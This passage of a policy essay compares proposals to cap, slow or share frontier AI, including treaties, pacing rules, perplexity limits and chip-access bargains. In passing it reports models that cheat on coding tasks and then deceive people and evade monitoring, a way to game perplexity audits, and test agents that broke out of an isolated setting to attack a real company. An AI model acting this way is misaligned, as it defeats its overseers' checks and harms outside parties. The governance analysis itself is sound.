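The United States and China would run the treaty's executive council at first, and countries that stayed out would face export controls and possibly sanctions. The draft therefore combines a cap with a spread limit. It is more equal than the NPT because its thresholds would be the same for every country. But it restricts new training while preserving access to current AI, so companies that had already trained models above the threshold could presumably keep using them, and no one else could train a comparable model. The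 NPT's cutoff date of 1 January 1967 similarly favored countries that had already tested nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Banning traits is also harder on developers than limiting compute, because a company knows how much compute it will use but may learn what a model can do only after training it. Because it would be only an American law, the bill could not bind foreign companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese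 company caught up.

### Proposals to slow down

Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development, not halt it, and calls this "pacing the frontier". He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. He sees the slowdown as urgent because, since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

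Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators in the first step would make it possible to check a promise to slow down, though they would not limit capability themselves. Anthropic committed to that step on its own. Amodei notes that some agreements among companies would be legally difficult without government support.

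Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both recursive self-improvement and the general pace of progress. For recursive self-improvement, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Government could also block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk.

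Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He supports the three chip bills before Congress, so he wants both to slow the leaders and to hold back those trying to catch up.

Anthropic took some of these steps voluntarily. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, but this limits access to the models rather than their capabilities.

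On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman want limits even if alignment succeeds, since a system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. Here they go further than MIRI, whose treaty could end once alignment and some other problems were solved.

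Unlike these proposals, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 does not limit how capable a company's models can be. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still help enforce a later cap, because auditors would already be inside the companies.

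### Measuring a cap by compute or by tests

Any cap needs a measure, and developers know how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Inspectors can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, and can stop a run before it produces a dangerous model. But compute becomes a worse measure of ability as methods improve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, many of them far less. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

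A cap can be based on tests that measure ability directly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, and regulators could in principle set a maximum score on it. Tests can also be designed to detect particular dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments in which novices attempt a simulated version of a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Some developers specify in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards.

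A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities only after training it. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, because no one can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. Tests also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Testing can itself be dangerous, as when the Hugging Face attack began during a test.

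### Perplexity

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The developer runs it on text that it did not see in training and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

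perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39.

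OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent for the first model to 47 percent for the last. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

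Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss also covers gains from better pretraining methods. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought it much better than a compute limit for that reason. But Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, points out that scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data. He also notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, the company made most of its progress after pretraining. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

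### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but considers it inadequate as a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Much of a model's ability to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an agent comes from that stage.

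The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports the figures behind this objection. The ability score is Anthropic's internal index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, capability scores rose from 130 to 140 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet with almost no change in loss.

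Kaplan also worries that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A model that learns by reward may learn to get the reward without doing what its developer wanted. Anthropic research from November 2025 found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A limit on pretraining could therefore push companies towards the stage of training that is more likely to teach those habits. They could also use the time under the limit to find better training methods.

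A company could also cheat on the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an example. A developer could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might miss a subtler one, or find it hard to say whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

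Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would help. They expect auditors to notice the worst cheating and companies to improve the standard over time. They worry more that companies will keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit prevents them from using. Capability could then jump when someone lifts or breaks the limit, or when a rival steals the methods. They would therefore also restrict research on those methods, as MIRI would.

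Kaplan's evidence is a strong argument against using loss as the only limit, but not against using it as one of several. Pachocki proposed something close to the latter. He wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea.

### How much time a delay buys

In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The delay postpones one large run, but the company's research continues, and the run that starts in January can include any improvements researchers find in the meantime.

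Waiting periods do more because they interrupt recursive self-improvement. According to the same model, a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are uncertain because they come from a model of a process no one has yet observed to the end.

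Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks the risk will remain high without many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks Amodei relies too much on what the United States can do alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

### What the companies stand to gain

The companies calling for a slower pace are also the ones in front, and the design of a cap affects whether they keep their lead. Under a fixed ceiling, the leaders stop and everyone else can catch up, whereas the order stays the same if all companies slow down in proportion. Amodei favours coordination partly because it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company that slows down alone has no such protection, and a six-week delay matters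 when, by his account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Critics doubt that the companies will hold back when it matters. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it absurd that Altman warns about the speed of a technology his own company is building. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes other companies to race by trying to lead, even though it wants to lead so that they will copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. But some of his positions run against Anthropic's interest. He opposes a federal law that would broadly stop states from passing stricter rules, and he does not want compliance with regulation to shield AI companies from lawsuits.

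Commercial secrecy also makes a cap harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said that the material could speed up other developers. This reason is convenient for the company but also fair, because publishing what outsiders need to judge a cap can reveal the methods that a spread limit is meant to contain. Pachocki accepted some of that risk when he published OpenAI's loss figures, which he acknowledged would help competitors see where the company stood. But his proposal does not name anyone to decide whether a company has crossed a limit, and Larsen and colleagues support it only if a reasonable third party makes that decision.

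## The case for trading restraint for access

A cap would restrict the leaders in AI and a spread limit would restrict everyone else, but supporters of either can offer those they restrict little beyond a safer world. A third group of proposals borrows more from the NPT. Countries would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for chips, use of the best models, money or a say in the rules.

### Chips as the reward

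In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on American export controls. A country would have to regulate its frontier developers to an international standard and keep track of its most advanced chips. If it passed inspection, it could import those chips in large quantities. Otherwise, the countries that make the chips would refuse to sell to it until it complied.

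Chips are good leverage because they go out of date too fast to stockpile, so a country that broke the rules and lost access to new ones would soon fall behind. Only a few firms would have to cooperate, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would inspect companies. It would start by comparing their published safety policies with their conduct, then check remotely how they used their chips, and perhaps eventually visit data centres. American companies would have to meet the same standards as others, and those standards might one day include government approval before each frontier training run. But they would face no limit on what they could build, and Belfield wants the agency to promote frontier AI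 as well as police it. He expects China to stay outside, partly because of its anger at the export controls and partly because Washington fears spying.

The scheme depends on frontier models needing ever more compute, and Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it. Some such improvements have been made since he wrote, and most of this year's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, which he describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

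*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) uses the same leverage but promises more. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems and the means to build them away from non-members. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients, mainly in the Global South, could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, help with adapting models to local needs, and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries "in the driver's seat" in setting out the benefits they want, a role non-nuclear states did not have in the NPT's early drafts.

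National regulators would enforce the rules. Experts from a central organisation would inspect the regulators' work, and member countries would review one another. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. This threat is weaker against the United States, which designs the leading chips, but it still has some force because Taiwan manufactures them using machines from the Netherlands. O'Keefe admits that governments may go easy on their own AI projects or on national champions. He leaves open whether China could join, but thinks the scheme would be much weaker if China stayed out and learned to make its own advanced chips.

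### A club of great powers

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) base their proposal on what great powers have accepted before. Their "NPT+" would keep the most powerful AI within a small group of major powers, which would agree on norms for using it. Everyone else would give up building such systems and receive economic help in return. They might also get to use the group's models over the internet, without holding the weights.

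Club members would give up very little. The design leaves them "wide latitude" so that nobody has to inspect American or Chinese laboratories. Governments would mostly track goods crossing borders, which is less intrusive, and members might disclose information such as their military doctrines to one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues think great powers would accept this more easily than a cap because cheating matters less, since the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

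They acknowledge that such a club could decay because excluded countries would resent the economic cost, firms inside the club would want to sell to those countries, and great powers would overlook violations by their friends. The bargain also requires the useful part of the technology to be separable from the dangerous part. If ordinary industry needs the same chips as dangerous AI, they think a restriction on those chips would be difficult or impossible to set up.

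### Limits that start with a test result

Another kind of exchange leaves everyone free to develop AI until tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. The Carnegie Endowment published a primer on these "if-then commitments" in September 2024. If a model can, for example, help someone make a chemical weapon, its developer delays release or further development until specified protections are in place. The leading developers will normally reach each trigger first, so the limits will apply to them first.

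In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for oversight. That bargain is difficult to copy because inspectors could tell weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel, but AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series that Hatz co-wrote, suggests if-then commitments as a way around this problem. These would have to rely on a list of dangerous capabilities instead.

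A treaty could make such commitments binding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one under which a network of government AI safety institutes would audit every model above a compute threshold, along with its developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risks unacceptable, they could order a pause, which would apply to the leaders too.

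The tests are the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody knows how to make them valid, reliable and comprehensive. They cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A government that wanted to keep going could therefore dispute almost any positive result. After an ambiguous result, work could continue if regulators had to prove the model dangerous, but would stop if the developer had to prove it safe.

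*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes limiting binding rules to a few extreme dangers. It draws on bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest to national regulators. The proposal has three layers. The first would bind every developer whose system exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and shows abilities well beyond earlier ones, and it would cover loss of control and biological, cyber or military misuse. The second is voluntary cooperation on matters such as testing methods and incident reports. The third would leave all other decisions to individual countries.

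Stauffacher thinks most countries will refuse the first layer if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He would therefore include access in the same agreement, through help adapting open-weight models, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. A United Nations scientific panel would review the threshold, but that is not the same as inspecting data centres. The threshold also looks too high already, because most of this year's Claude models would not be covered if a system has to meet both the compute test and the capability test.

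### What there is to share

Some proposals focus mainly on sharing AI's benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, combines redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Countries in the "Global Majority" would gain most. None of these measures would cap the leaders or set up an inspectorate.

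GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* points out that sharing resources could help more countries develop their own AI, which many want, but could also spread powerful systems. Sharing money avoids that problem. For instance, a global fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally, but the dividends would not give countries any control over the technology.

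Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose the most sharing, though only between the United States and China. The two governments would merge leading companies into one laboratory, fund it well enough to stay ahead of all others, and split the computing power for running its models about equally. Goldstein and Salib reject a simple promise to exchange models because either side could keep a better one secret. A joint laboratory would remove the reason to race without capping anyone. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the risk of espionage and theft.

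| Proposal | Who gives up what | Who gets what | Who inspects | Limits on the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Members accept safety rules and chip tracking | Compliant members can import advanced chips | New international agency | Same safety rules, no ceiling |
| Chips for Peace | Members regulate frontier AI; the biggest winners pay | Members get chips; poorer ones also get models, training or cash | Central experts and other members | Same safety rules, enforced by their own regulators |
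| NPT+ | Outsiders give up building the most powerful AI | Outsiders get economic help and remote use of models | Mostly governments tracking exports | Norms of use only |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Developers accept audits and possible pauses | Everyone may continue while risks are acceptable | Network of government institutes | Yes, and they meet them first |
| Oxford framework | The biggest winners share gains; dangerous capabilities do not spread | Global Majority countries get money, technology and skills | Not among its three elements | Not among its three elements |
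| ICT4Peace's three layers | Developers above the threshold accept binding rules | Other countries get open models and shared computing | A UN panel reviews the threshold only | Yes, above the threshold |

### When a state would join

A government deciding whether to join one of these agreements can compare what it gains with what it forgoes. Let B be the value of the benefits it gets only as a member, and F the value of what it gives up, such as its own frontier AI programme. Let L be its loss if a catastrophe happens, p₀ the chance of one if it stays out, and p₁ the chance if it joins. It should join if

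B + (p₀ − p₁) × L > F

Suppose a state would give up $50 billion by joining (F), gain access worth $30 billion (B), and lose $1,000 billion in a catastrophe (L). All figures in this example are invented. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if the state stays out and 4 percent if it joins, because one more country is being careful. Joining therefore reduces its expected loss by 1 percent of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion. Together with the access, the state gains $40 billion by joining, which is less than the $50 billion it would give up, so it stays out.

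Now suppose the leader offers to cap its own AI if this state joins, and the cap would lower the chance of catastrophe by a further two points, to 2 percent. The reduction in risk is then worth $30 billion, the total gain is $60 billion, and the state joins. The benefits are the same as before, but joining now also reduces the risk from the leader's AI.

This works only if the leader's cap depends on whether the state joins. If the leader would cap itself anyway, the chance is already 3 percent with the state outside and 2 percent with it inside. Joining is again worth only $10 billion in safety, and the state does better to stay out and still benefit from the leader's restraint. The problem is worse with a hundred small countries, since no leader would abandon a cap because one of them refused to join. That is a good reason to rely on benefits that a seller can withhold, as Belfield and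 O'Keefe do with chips.

A cap could also raise or lower F, which is what a country gives up by abandoning its programme. The country may give up less if its rival has stopped pulling ahead, or more because a capped rival is easier to catch.

The benefit of joining (B) also depends on rival offers. According to NIPP, an American security think tank, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 that would offer its own technology sharing. If a country could get similar help from China with fewer conditions, less of what the United States offers would count towards B. Export controls increase B by making it worse to stay outside, but part of the benefit is then relief from a restriction that the other members imposed.

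### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

The condition for joining covers a single decision, but an agreement has to survive for years while the technology changes. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models that longer problem. In each period, a leader and a laggard each decide whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both. Any discovery might produce "transformative AI", and neither side knows in advance which one will. The first side to reach it gains in every later period, while the other loses.

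Ordinary discoveries have value along the way. If both states have a discovery, they split its value equally, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of the value. The leader can also give the other state some of what it knows.

In the bargain that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader shares nothing when it reaches transformative AI. If either side breaks the bargain, both stop cooperating for good and the race resumes. The leader gives up some of its commercial advantage but is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard can no longer win, but it gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for the research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it passes on only what it has tested.

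Whether both sides will keep the bargain depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are and how far the leader is ahead of the laggard. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard may drop out without getting anything in return, or the leader may share knowledge just to avoid the accidents that a second researcher would cause. If ordinary discoveries are worth a great deal, no gap will lead both sides to keep the bargain. A laggard far enough behind would accept it, but a leader that far ahead would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

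Trading restraint for access works only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share. This middle range exists only if discoveries come often enough, each is unlikely to produce transformative AI, and the stakes of winning are high.

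In one example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and one discovery in ten produces transformative AI. Winning brings a gain of 1 unit per period, and losing brings a loss of 4. The bargain then works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more the leader does. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, since the bargain fails at every gap if the loss is only 1. In that case the laggard would accept it even from close behind, but the leader doesn't fear a race enough to give anything away.

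The bargain can survive some secrecy. A laggard that can do research in secret may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is far off, or if accidents are likely or would be severe. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers, but the deal may then collapse through bad luck if the leader has nothing new to hand over when a transfer is due.

Money sometimes works where shared knowledge does not, but paying the laggard in cash lets the gap grow until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race. The leader can then stop paying, and a laggard that foresees this will not agree in the first place. Shared knowledge avoids the problem because it preserves the laggard's ability to start racing again.

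This result is awkward for several of the proposals above. Remote use of a model resembles cash, since the leader can cut it off and the user learns little about building one. Yet O'Keefe wants benefits that a country cannot keep after breaking the agreement. Similarly, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, favours easy approval for chip sales between members but not for chipmaking machines, because a country could join, build up its own industry and then leave. Both try to stop countries from keeping their gains after leaving, but in the model, the ability to keep those gains makes the laggard's threat credible.

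Stafford and Trager present the NPT as a real case of their bargain, although scholars dispute how much nuclear assistance led states to show restraint. Their model leaves out limits on the leader, so it shows how to stop a second state from racing but not how to cap the first. They also accept that for the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on some research might be better.

### Rules for the followers

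People who favour an exchange worry that most versions of it would restrict the followers more than the leaders. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a stratified international system is probably unavoidable under NPT+. Belfield expects critics to call his agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, and thinks large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* goes further and predicts that benefit-sharing will reinforce American and Chinese dominance. Some supporters want benefit-sharing to protect the American lead. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists securing that lead as one use of sharing, since it would leave more time for safety work, and distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power.

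Belfield replies that export controls already exist, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to get chips. This is a fair answer for China, but it is less convincing for the many countries that can now buy advanced chips without passing an inspection, because his agreement would require one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues reply more generally that great powers will not accept much more restraint. They find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case, because its nuclear-armed members already had a better weapon, it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once such defences began to look workable. On this view, an unequal agreement is better than an equal one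 that the strongest countries refuse to sign.

This explains why leaders would prefer such an agreement, but not why followers would accept it. In the invented example, the state refuses $30 billion in benefits when the leader accepts no cap, and joins only if the offer rises above $40 billion. Leaders who don't want a cap can therefore still win agreement by offering more. But larger benefits for followers do not make the leaders' own AI any safer, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that NPT+ would not be enough if the temptation to take dangerous risks never fades. The if-then commitments and Stauffacher's first layer answer the objection better, because they apply the same rule to anyone who builds a dangerous system. They also require the great powers to accept a kind of limit for which Emery-Xu and colleagues found no precedent.

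## The case for preparing for spread instead

Caps on frontier AI, limits on its spread, and bargains that combine the two all depend on governments keeping powerful AI from at least some people. Some researchers doubt this can work for long. They would put most of the effort into helping society withstand dangerous AI abilities once they are widely available.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner accepts most of the case for limiting spread. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe.

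Toner disagrees about the remedy because of how costs change. Training the best model costs more every year, but reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper. Chip controls can therefore affect who builds the largest systems, but a terrorist who wants help making smallpox needs only a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting cheaper to match once a model has reached it. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but they would end up checking anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

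Her alternative is to prepare for a dangerous AI ability before it spreads, during a period she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when researchers can clearly forecast that AI will soon have the ability. A frontier developer then builds a model with that ability and keeps the weights private. Other developers gradually learn to reproduce it more cheaply, and the buffer ends when the ability is widely available. Until then, governments and companies can prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do.

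The buffer is long enough if the preparations take less time than the spread. Suppose forecasters see an ability coming six months before any model has it, and an open-weight equivalent appears eighteen months after the first model. The buffer is then 24 months. If power companies need 30 months to replace their vulnerable systems, they are exposed for six. Forecasting the ability three months earlier and delaying the open release by three months would close the gap, as would finishing the work six months sooner. (These figures are invented.)

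Toner supports both ways of lengthening the buffer. Developers can run trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and can delay open releases. She suggests that governments use the buffer to teach power and water companies what cyberattacks to expect, and to encourage security firms to build the newest AI into defensive software. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

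Her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is smaller than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, but they also describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed adaptation as a complement to limits on AI. The remaining dispute is mostly over where the money and political effort should go.

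Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, without warning. She does not extend her argument to loss of control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Someone could therefore accept her argument about misuse and still want a cap to guard against loss of control.

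### Concentrated power and brittle defences

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and advise policymakers to reject nonproliferation. They think governments could not enforce it, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, officials would have to monitor ever smaller data centres.

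"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would do harm even where it worked. With fewer developers, more products would depend on the same model, and an attack that worked on one would work on all of them, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access needed to study safety. And a country that relied on keeping models secret would have few other defences if someone leaked the weights.

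Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect safeguards inside the models to be enough to prevent misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a user who is selling shoes from one who is stealing passwords. They would rely mainly on defences at the point where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browser protections and staff training.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this approach resilience. Most of their proposals would help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. But they also favour open models and more competition, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend both because they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk. One of their reasons is that a system with bad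 judgment would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face weakens that argument, because the OpenAI agents responsible were in a supposedly isolated test and still attacked a real company, although stronger security at Hugging Face would also have helped.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) that AI's unpredictable dangers justify unusual government powers. They reply that enforcing the NPT took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched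 uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, so they expect controls to escalate from chips to open-weight models and perhaps to the movement of researchers. They point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

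By one definition, a government intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order against Fable and Mythos came close to meeting all three criteria.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and utilities to act together, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. This is also a problem for their own position, which depends on a kind of competence they say Washington lacks.

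Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have changed their view of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a new research organisation in November and called advanced AI "transformative". They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but now say these need serious reform. They still believe that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that AI does far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

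The new version puts more emphasis on resilience. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence and want to make it central because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They describe their aim as reducing risk "beyond aligning AI models and non-proliferation", which is milder than the 2025 advice to reject nonproliferation. The shift makes their position harder to dismiss as complacency about AI, but it also makes that position depend more on society having time to prepare. There will be less time if capabilities improve quickly, and society will need more of it if institutions change slowly.

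### Restricting open-weight models

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models may reduce safety. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that most countries cannot train a frontier model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs, the chips that AI mostly runs on. Countries that cannot train a frontier model can still adapt an open-weight model and run it on ordinary servers. If governments restrict such models without offering an approved alternative, he expects people to turn to informal copies and to suppliers outside Western rules, where there is little oversight.

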